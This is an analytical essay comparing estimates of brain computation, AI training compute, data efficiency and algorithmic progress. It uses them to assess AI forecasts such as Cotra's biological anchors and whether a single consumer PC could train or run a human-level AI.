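A machine that can run a human-level system may be far too slow to train one, because a model may process only a few thousand tokens to answer a question but trillions during training.

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much computing it takes to produce an adult mind. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. An RTX 5090 that sustains 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 320 years to do as much. Training on 320 cards would take a year, and the cards would cost about $2 million at November 2026 prices. A single card could then run the finished program at a tenth of human speed, if the program fitted in its memory.

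The lifetime figure is as uncertain as F. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^22 FLOP, which one card could perform in about three years. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it comes to 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same card 32,000 years. The lowest estimates therefore give some reason to think that a person could train a human-level system at home, but that person would need a learning method as good as the brain's and a way to train a large model in 32 GB of memory.

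Developers would also have to get training right the first time. A child is born with a learning method that works, but developers have to experiment to find one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for the whole project, including experiments.

### How large real training runs are

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for several models with the lifetime figure. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4 comes from a later Epoch AI summary.

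| | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes | Years on one card at 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 1 | 320 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 6,700 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | 12,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | 20,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 48,000 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | 150,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 160,000 |

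Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and of its training data, so Epoch could calculate its total training compute directly. Epoch inferred the figure for GPT-4.5 from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

In July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch, but some newer runs are probably larger. One unofficial estimate for the largest models of 2026 is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1,300 lifetimes. It assumes that a leading company could use 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for three months at 40% of their peak speed.

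### Why models use more than a lifetime

These models are still worse than people at long tasks and at learning on the job, even though training them took hundreds of times as much computation as the brain is estimated to perform in a lifetime. The estimate for the brain may be too low. To match the compute used to train Grok 4 over a lifetime, the brain would have to perform 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is five times the top of Carlsmith's range but well below the ceiling set by Landauer's limit. An underestimate could explain most of the gap in compute, but it wouldn't explain why children need so much less text.

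Evolution may have done part of the brain's training before birth. A good learning rule, a plan for the brain's wiring and a set of instincts could all fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters of two bits each and so holds at most about 750 megabytes. Finding them may have taken evolution an enormous amount of trial and error. The genome is too small to hold the strengths of individual synapses, because the strengths of 10^14 synapses take up 59 terabytes.

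Another explanation is that brains have better learning algorithms. Developers have repeatedly found ways to get the same results from less training, so the standard methods can't be the best possible. Nobody knows how much of the gap a better algorithm could close, because the brain's learning algorithm is unknown.

Models also learn things that no single person does. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out the corrections. Epoch's compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B therefore implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. A person reading 200 words a minute without a break would need more than 110,000 years to read them all. The text covers law, medicine, programming and many languages, so a model that learned only what one person knows might need much less training.

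All four explanations could be partly right. If models need so much compute to train because they learn too much or learn badly, better methods could greatly reduce it. If the brain does far more than 10^15 FLOP/s, a PC may be too slow even to run a human-level model, let alone train one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, used figures like these to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, she estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, then worked out when developers could afford it, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

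Cotra estimated the training compute required by taking a weighted average of several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computing a brain does in a human lifetime. Another was all the computing that nervous systems have done during evolution, almost all of it in nematode worms. She put the evolutionary total at about 10^41 FLOP, not the 10^45 that Astral Codex Ten gives.

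Other anchors assumed a model that uses about as much computing per second as a brain but learns by the methods of current AI. The compute needed for training then depends on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on its performance, which Cotra called the horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that a model runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^13 attempts to learn. Training takes 10^28 FLOP if each attempt lasts a second, and nearly 10^33 if each lasts a day. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years.

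Ajeya Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. He also pointed to the record of such forecasts, including Moravec's projection in *Mind Children* (1988) that strong AI would arrive in about 2010.

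Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation behind Cotra's forecast irrelevant. One reply is that the forecast would still be a rough upper limit on the date, since better methods could only bring it forward. But this holds only if the known methods would work with the estimated amount of computing power, and people who don't know how to build something can easily use more than ten times as much as they need. A defender of the forecast also replied that Yudkowsky had mostly criticised assumptions about AI development that Cotra's report explicitly does not make.

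The comparison with power is a good argument against the lifetime anchor, which sets a machine's requirement at about the brain's total computation. It is weaker against the anchors based on current AI methods, because they use measurements of how machines learn. But these anchors also start from the brain's computing per second, so the uncertainty about F affects them too.

### How the forecast has held up

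By 2026 most forecasters thought a median date in the 2050s was much too late, and Cotra had already moved hers to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error more to her assumed growth rates than to her anchors. Cotra expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In a 2025 review, John Crox used Epoch's data to estimate 10.7-fold growth a year, with most of the difference coming from faster progress in algorithms. Over six years, effective compute would grow about 2,200-fold at the first rate and 1.5 million-fold at the second.

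Crox put the higher growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour because 2030 matches what many people now expect. The match is weak confirmation, because the same recent progress that raised the growth rates also shaped those expectations, and no human-level system exists yet to show how much compute one takes.

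The evidence so far counts against the simplest anchor, the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models trained with at least ten times that much compute, and none was human-level. So 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the methods developers used, though it might be enough with better ones.

Astral Codex Ten also considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because AI systems already do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of human level. But Cotra's horizon is the time a model waits for feedback in training, which can be much shorter than the tasks it later performs. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback on each prediction, and this has helped them do work that takes people hours. Their success is some evidence that training needs fewer long attempts than her higher estimates assumed.

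Yudkowsky was right that a forecast of the 2050s was probably too late. But Astral Codex Ten judges that the new kind of method he expected has not appeared, and progress since 2020 has mostly come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. The blogger Nostalgebraist's criticism has held up better. He argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned in passing that she had based her forecast for algorithms on a single paper about image classifiers.

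### Words heard and tokens read

Children learn to talk from very little language. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age thirteen. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, give a higher figure of about 50 million words by age five, when children's grammar is already much like an adult's.

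According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as a child. The gap is wider for the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 12 trillion words, about 120,000 times the 100 million that a child might hear by their early teens.

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that children make up the difference through vision. If a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years, and each of the two million nerve fibres from its eyes carries one byte a second, the child receives about 115 TB of visual data. That is more than the roughly 62 TB of text used to train Llama 3.1 405B, counting four bytes per token.

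Counting bytes exaggerates how much vision teaches, because most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier. Children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason, so neither requires sight. They still have touch, hearing and other people who respond to them, none of which a model gets from text. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about experience in general than about vision.

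### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, with a limit of 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

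In Bazin and colleagues' comparison of the best results, GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined judgements score 96%. The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists debate. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on less data scored 65% on a test of these constructions and did barely better than guessing at forming questions.

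Linguists have long argued over whether children could learn grammar from so few examples without some inborn knowledge of it. These results don't settle the matter because, as Bazin and colleagues point out, the models' failure doesn't prove that every learner without such knowledge would fail.

The models also had some advantages over a child. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech addressed to children, and most entrants go over their text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. In one study, models trained on Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score as models trained on transcripts of conversations with children.

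BabyLM models use very little computing. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, trained a version of GPT-BERT with 120 million parameters on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. This takes around 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the lifetime figure. An RTX 5090 could do it in a little over three hours. The model has roughly as many words to learn from as a child does but uses far less computing, so its weak results don't prove that its learning algorithm is worse than the brain's.

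Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and scores in the challenge's two main text tracks. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the best version of the previous year's winner, which they had retrained as a baseline. They found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from examples given in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the mechanisms needed for this appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

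Grammar takes less data to learn than most other abilities. Some of the small models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a grammar test, but scored well below it on GLUE, a set of broader language tests. Much of the extra text used to train large models must therefore improve abilities other than grammar.

The BabyLM challenge has also tested whether pictures help, with poor results. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models that year. The only such entry in 2025 also did worse than the organisers' models. But the organisers supplied the images in a processed form that may have held entrants back, and a separate workshop paper reported models that did beat the organisers' models. The dataset had 2.9 million still images, about as many as a child would see in 800 hours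 at one new view a second. A child also moves around and handles things, so these results are weak evidence against the argument from vision.

### Learning more from less text

Recent work shows that developers can replace some data with compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how good models could get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, models that were too large or were trained on the text too many times began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text.

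Kim and colleagues prevented much of this with two changes. They used a penalty on large parameter values that was up to about 30 times as strong as usual, which let bigger models keep improving. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which may work because each model picks up different patterns in the same text. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best recipe. That figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size, so nobody could reach it exactly, and they only predict that the gain would persist with far more text.

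In March 2026 the research group Q Labs claimed a tenfold gain in data efficiency. According to a summary of its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a set of models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. That is 180 parameters per token, while the usual rule for using compute efficiently is about one parameter per 20 tokens.

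A factor of five or ten is large for such simple changes, and it supports the view that today's learning algorithms waste data. But it is small compared with the 120,000-fold gap in data between Llama 3.1 405B and a child. These methods save data by using more compute, which makes training on a PC harder. They need not make the finished model harder to run. Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight models into one model an eighth of the group's total size, which kept 83% of the benefit.

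### Whether text or tasks are running out

As of 2026, a shortage of text had not yet prevented developers from building better models, but the largest training runs were close to using up the supply. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute spent on training models on text quadruples each year. If developers divide the extra compute efficiently between larger models and more data, they need about twice as many tokens each time compute quadruples.

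The unofficial estimate of 2026's training runs assumes that developers have 200 trillion tokens of usable data of all kinds. Llama 3.1 405B used 15.6 trillion in 2024. If the amount doubled every year, the largest runs would reach 200 trillion in early 2028. According to the unofficial estimate, a 2026 model would need 160 trillion tokens and a 2027 model 350 trillion. Both calculations depend on a guess about the total, since companies do not publish how much data they hold.

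Developers could continue past that point by training on the same text again or by generating new text with existing models. Kim and colleagues got their best single models from 8 to 16 passes over the same text, though they used very small amounts of text. Each increase in compute would then probably bring a smaller improvement.

Training on more text also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people in the field suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

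Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires tasks whose results can be graded reliably. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, and in a game like Go a program can practice endlessly by playing itself. Managing a project or choosing a research question is much harder to grade, and the results may take months to appear.

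A rough calculation suggests that developers could run short of good tasks before they run short of compute. At its highest effort, Qwen3.8 27B uses about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP to answer one task. Half of GPT-4's training compute would be enough for more than two billion attempts, not counting the compute needed to update the model. If a model stopped learning from a task after a thousand attempts, developers would need over two million different tasks to use that much compute.

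Companies keep their collections of tasks private, so outsiders can't tell whether they have that many. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it worked out how to scale the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning. This suggests that in 2025 OpenAI could not yet make good use of all the compute it could have used for those stages. A shortage of suitable tasks may have been one reason, but a lack of time or good methods may also have been.

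## Whether hardware, algorithms or data is the bottleneck

A resource is a bottleneck if more of it, with nothing else changed, would bring human-level AI sooner. Hardware is a bottleneck if giving every developer ten times as much computing power tomorrow, but no new ideas or data, would have that effect. Algorithms are a bottleneck if teaching developers the best methods of 2036, but leaving them with their present machines and data, would do so. More than one resource can be a bottleneck, so it also matters how much time each would save.

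Even if a PC is fast enough to run a human-level program, hardware could still be the bottleneck, because developers also need hardware to create the program. According to a post on Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write. Suppose a human-level program would run on one RTX 5090, but known methods could produce it only with 10^29 FLOP of training, 200 times as much as the largest known run. A shortage of hardware would then delay the program even though a PC could run it.

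### The overhang argument

A hardware overhang exists when there is enough hardware for some capability before anyone has the software. In *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* (2021), lsusr used the opposite name for the same situation, and accepted the correction when a commenter pointed this out. The post makes five predictions:

1. Today's neural networks learn so inefficiently from data that no amount of scaling will let them match human brains in every domain, leaving robotics aside.
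2. The brain uses a radically different learning algorithm, which gains much more from extra data.
3. A handful of scientific papers, about as long and complex as Einstein's of 1905, could describe this algorithm.
4. Within ten years of its publication, people will run it at scale on computers.
5. Within another ten years, a venture-backed startup will be able to afford to run it at a scale beyond the smartest human.

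The last two predictions allow up to twenty years for engineering and better chips, so they do not imply that a 2021 PC was enough. In *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, lsusr went further, giving a probability above 50% that a startup could build a superintelligence on off-the-shelf hardware. But a startup can buy thousands of graphics cards, so this is still a weaker claim than one about a single machine.

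The argument depends mostly on the third prediction, which lsusr calls "just gut instinct". If the brain's core algorithm is too complicated to describe in a few papers, lsusr expects no superintelligence before 2121. The commenter Donald Hobson replied that evolution could have stumbled on a very complicated algorithm even though simpler ones would work. Deep learning and evolution itself, for example, are fairly simple.

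Hobson also objected to the search for a single missing ingredient. He thought superintelligence could probably be reached either by running existing algorithms on more hardware or by running better algorithms on existing hardware. The open questions are how much improvement each route would need and how long it would take. This is a good objection to lsusr's case against hardware, which considers only existing algorithms.

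lsusr dismissed data as a limit because the internet holds more of it than one person's genome and life experience together. Developers may still lack particular kinds of data, such as long tasks with reliable grades. On the other hand, children learn to talk from so few words that a shortage of text is partly a shortage of good learning algorithms.

Another commenter denied that there was any hardware overhang, reasoning that a computer has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons, but a neuron has thousands of connections and a transistor perhaps ten. This comparison leaves out speed. A transistor in a PC can switch more than a billion times for each time a typical neuron fires, so the number of parts is a poor measure of how much computing either can do.

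### Byrnes's case for a missing algorithm

Byrnes supports a similar view with an estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate but uses 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and only one FLOP for each. He then divides the result by about 100, because programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons.

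Byrnes's best illustration is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt at an exact emulator struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC. Emulators good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, at less than a hundredth of that clock speed. The example shows that a saving in computing power of this size is possible, but Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for using a factor of 100 for the brain. He treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

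Byrnes also argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of learned information. From a rough comparison with language models, he estimated that a tenth of the cortex holds about 10^10 bits, so the whole cortex holds about 10^11. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years gives nearly the same total. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also accepted that a learner needs spare capacity to keep track of many ideas that turn out to be false. A 100 GB program would not fit in the memory of an RTX 5090 and would slightly exceed that of a 96 GB workstation card. He nonetheless kept his 75% probability that one gaming PC is enough.

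Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, extended the claim from running a human-level system to training one. He thinks a consumer graphics card would be enough for both, given a kind of AI that nobody has yet invented. He cites the cortex as evidence that this kind of AI is possible, because he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for the genome to specify. People invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, although evolution shaped it for none of them. He expects large language models will never do as much without human help, because they get most of their ability from imitating human text.

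Once someone has a promising version of the new method, he expects superintelligence to take zero to 30 more person-years of research. He also suggests that training from scratch would take a couple of weeks. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s, one card needs twenty years to do as much computing as a brain does in its first twenty years. Training in two weeks would therefore take about 520 cards, worth over $3 million at November 2026 prices, unless the program learned much faster than a child.

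If he is right, there is already a large hardware overhang. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developing human-level AI sooner might be safer because fewer powerful chips would be waiting to run it. Byrnes replied that it was too late for this to help much, since about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards had apparently already been sold.

### Objections to Byrnes

The most obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable method by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with so much profit at stake seldom make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. But he points out that wheels on suitcases were a simple idea that came late, and that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize, may have a short proof that is hard to find.

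A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* concluded that most gains in deep learning come from scale, because several rivals to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, match it without substantially beating it. Another replied that the rivals might share a limit because they all take the same overall approach. The evidence fits both explanations, since none of these designs learns in the way Byrnes has in mind.

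A third participant saw no reason to expect a breakthrough within ten years from neuroscience, an old field that has not found the brain's core algorithm. Someone replied that experiments at the brain's scale had only just become affordable. A training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps a human lifetime's worth of brain computation, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. This reply supports Byrnes's view on timing, but it also implies that hardware is part of the reason nobody has found the algorithm. If researchers need many runs of this size to discover it, cheaper hardware would help them find it sooner.

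Other commenters complained that his boldest claims rest on intuition. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* singled out his claim that very little research separates an unimpressive system from a superintelligent one. Byrnes says he will not argue for his view that language models cannot reach that level. The brain shows that some learning algorithm produces human-level ability from little text, though nobody knows what that algorithm is. His estimates of how easily people could find it and get it running on a PC are much more speculative.

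### What a human-level worker would cost in 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that computing will probably remain too expensive for AI to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 for less than $25 an hour. They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and estimate that hardware is about five orders of magnitude worse than the brain in both cost and energy. They expect hardware to improve by no more than two orders of magnitude in fifteen years. Allowing for wide uncertainty about how much computing the software will need, they give a 16% chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour.

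At 2026 prices, buying and running an RTX 5090 costs roughly 25 cents an hour. The card's $6,500 price comes to 15 cents an hour if it runs day and night for five years, and electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about 9 cents. The table assumes that each card sustains 10^14 FLOP/s and ignores the cost of connecting the cards.

| Computing needed | RTX 5090s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure | 10 | $2.50 |
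| 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range | 1,000 | $250 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure | 1 million | $250,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s, their higher figure | 10 million | $2.5 million |

The last two costs are roughly 10,000 and 100,000 times $25, so their estimate of the shortfall is about right if their estimate for the brain is right. Their caution about hardware has also proved justified for consumer cards, since the RTX 5090 is only modestly faster than the RTX 4090 and has become much more expensive.

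Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for the brain is much harder to defend. It is at least 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and at 10^21 FLOP/s the brain would use less energy per FLOP than Landauer's limit allows for an ordinary arithmetic circuit. They give an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of their estimate, but Carlsmith's central figure falls outside even that band. At Carlsmith's central figure, a human-level worker would cost $2.50 an hour today if someone had the program.

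Memory could still make the program expensive to run. If it had to store a separate value for every synapse, it would need at least 1,840 cards, and each copy would cost about $460 an hour unless many copies shared the cards.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten estimates to get a 0.4% probability of transformative AI by 2043. If running costs were certain to be low enough, the probability would rise only to 2.5%. Their other conditions include cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip factories, and no delay from war or regulation. A human-level program could therefore exist well before 2043 even if their estimate is right.

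### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the term is misleading because part of the saving comes from better data.

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predicted text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly reductions of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026) lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI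 company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and an estimate based on falling prices gives threefold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher range, from 16-fold to 60-fold. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly later developers could match an earlier model's ability with less compute.

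Some of the difference comes from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where some of them work, notes that their method does not cover tasks such as coding and mathematics. MIRI included post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that these stages should be counted because they let a small model match a larger one that has not gone through them.

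According to a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the high result also depends on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 as starting points. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching such a model with less compute is easier than improving on the most efficient methods of its day. MIRI's figure may therefore be a fair guide to how quickly the compute needed for an already demonstrated ability falls, but overstate how quickly the best methods improve.

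*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects further estimates. Two are for the whole process of making a model, with savings of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. For pre-training, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

The spread matters greatly for training on a PC. Suppose the first human-level model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, about as much as the largest runs of 2026. One RTX 5090 would need over 300,000 years. The table shows how long algorithms would have to improve at a steady rate before the card could finish in one year, assuming that the model fits in its memory and that the efficiency gains apply on a small machine.

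| Saving in training compute per year | Years until one card could train the model in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 31 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 14 |
| 3-fold (text prediction) | 12 |
| 10-fold (whole process, higher estimate) | 6 |
| 60-fold (catching up, highest estimate) | 3 |

### Gains that depend on scale

It is doubtful that the savings apply on a small machine. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models, measured how much worse the models became, and found that these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold. Together, these explain at most a 100-fold gain,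 leaving a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the remainder to methods that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. According to a summary of the paper, such methods account for most of the past decade's gains in pre-training. For example, if a new method halved the compute needed for a run of 10^18 FLOP, and the saving doubled with every tenfold increase in size, the saving at 10^25 FLOP would be 256-fold. An RTX 5090 training for a year would do about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and at that size the saving would be only about 22-fold.

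If most progress is like this, developers have gained so much from algorithms partly because they kept buying hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as moderate evidence that trying to limit algorithmic progress without also limiting compute would fail. Scale dependence also makes discovery on a PC harder, because an important method can show little benefit in a small experiment.

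The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that developers can still save a lot of computation when hardware is short. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of accelerator time. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on faster chips. But DeepSeek's most useful innovations also work best at scale, and the V3 run would have taken 318 years on a single accelerator.

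Byrnes argues that these findings about language models would not carry over to a brain-like method, because he thinks the long series of improvements reflects language models' reliance on data and compute. The brain is some evidence for his view, since it learns from so little text. But nobody has made such a method work on a computer, so nobody has measured how its efficiency changes with scale.

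### Whether research can replace compute

Developers use more computing to look for good methods than to apply them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models are similar. At the same ratio, a project whose final run took 10^24 FLOP, about a human lifetime's worth, would need 10^25 FLOP in all, which would take one RTX 5090 about 3,200 years.

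This ratio describes the practice of well-funded developers, who might manage with fewer experiments if they had to. Economists therefore ask whether extra research effort can substitute for compute. If it can, a million AI researchers could keep improving algorithms on a fixed number of chips, but if the two are strong complements, most of those researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

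The effects of researchers and compute are hard to separate in the historical record because staff and chips have grown together. Leading companies' staff grew by a factor of two or three a year, and the stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the effects by studying how companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

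Automating part of the research may help only for a while. In one example, two necessary processes each account for half the computing used to train a model. If AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total only halves, and further progress depends on the other. Some improvements also have a limit, since code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed.

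Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more hardware or people if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase required. They think the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out its reaching 15% soon. Both percentages are very uncertain, partly because companies publish little about how they divide their research spending.

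For a developer with a data centre, compute and algorithms are both bottlenecks. Data may be one too, although better algorithms can learn more from the same data. For someone with one PC, a much better algorithm would matter far more than ten more PCs, which would hardly help to train a human-level model by known methods.

### Moravec's forecast and its successors

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was good. Consumer graphics cards reached his figure of 10^14 calculations per second in the 2020s. The RTX 4090 came close in 32-bit arithmetic, and the RTX 5090 narrowly passed it in 2025. But in *Mind Children*, Moravec envisioned a $1,000 personal computer, and an RTX 5090 alone now costs more than six times that.

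In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that human-level intelligence would require ten trillion operations a second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 PC by 2030. The RTX 4090 graphics card ran at eight times that speed in 2023. Yudkowsky counted the book as a failed prediction of strong AI in about 2010, though the book's 2010 date was for hardware.

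No one has yet written a human-level program for these machines, and a PC does not have enough memory to store the brain's synapses. Moravec's correct forecast about chips is therefore not evidence that his estimate for the brain was right. If human-level intelligence requires 10^17 operations per second, the hardware he was waiting for is still a thousand times too slow.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell claims that models such as Moravec's have predicted events substantially better than Yudkowsky's. AI has improved as developers used more compute, which is evidence that hardware matters. But forecasts based on the brain have also been too late, as Cotra's median of 2052 probably is.

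Forecasters now rely less on estimates of the brain's computing to predict dates. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, use test scores and research spending instead. Forecasters still use the brain to estimate how far AI could eventually improve. Davidson and colleagues assumed that a future model would take 10^29 FLOP to train, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime, which leaves room for software to become five orders of magnitude more efficient. They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not find the best possible algorithms, which puts the middle of the range at 13. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead would lower that to about 11, and assuming the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s would lower it by another two.
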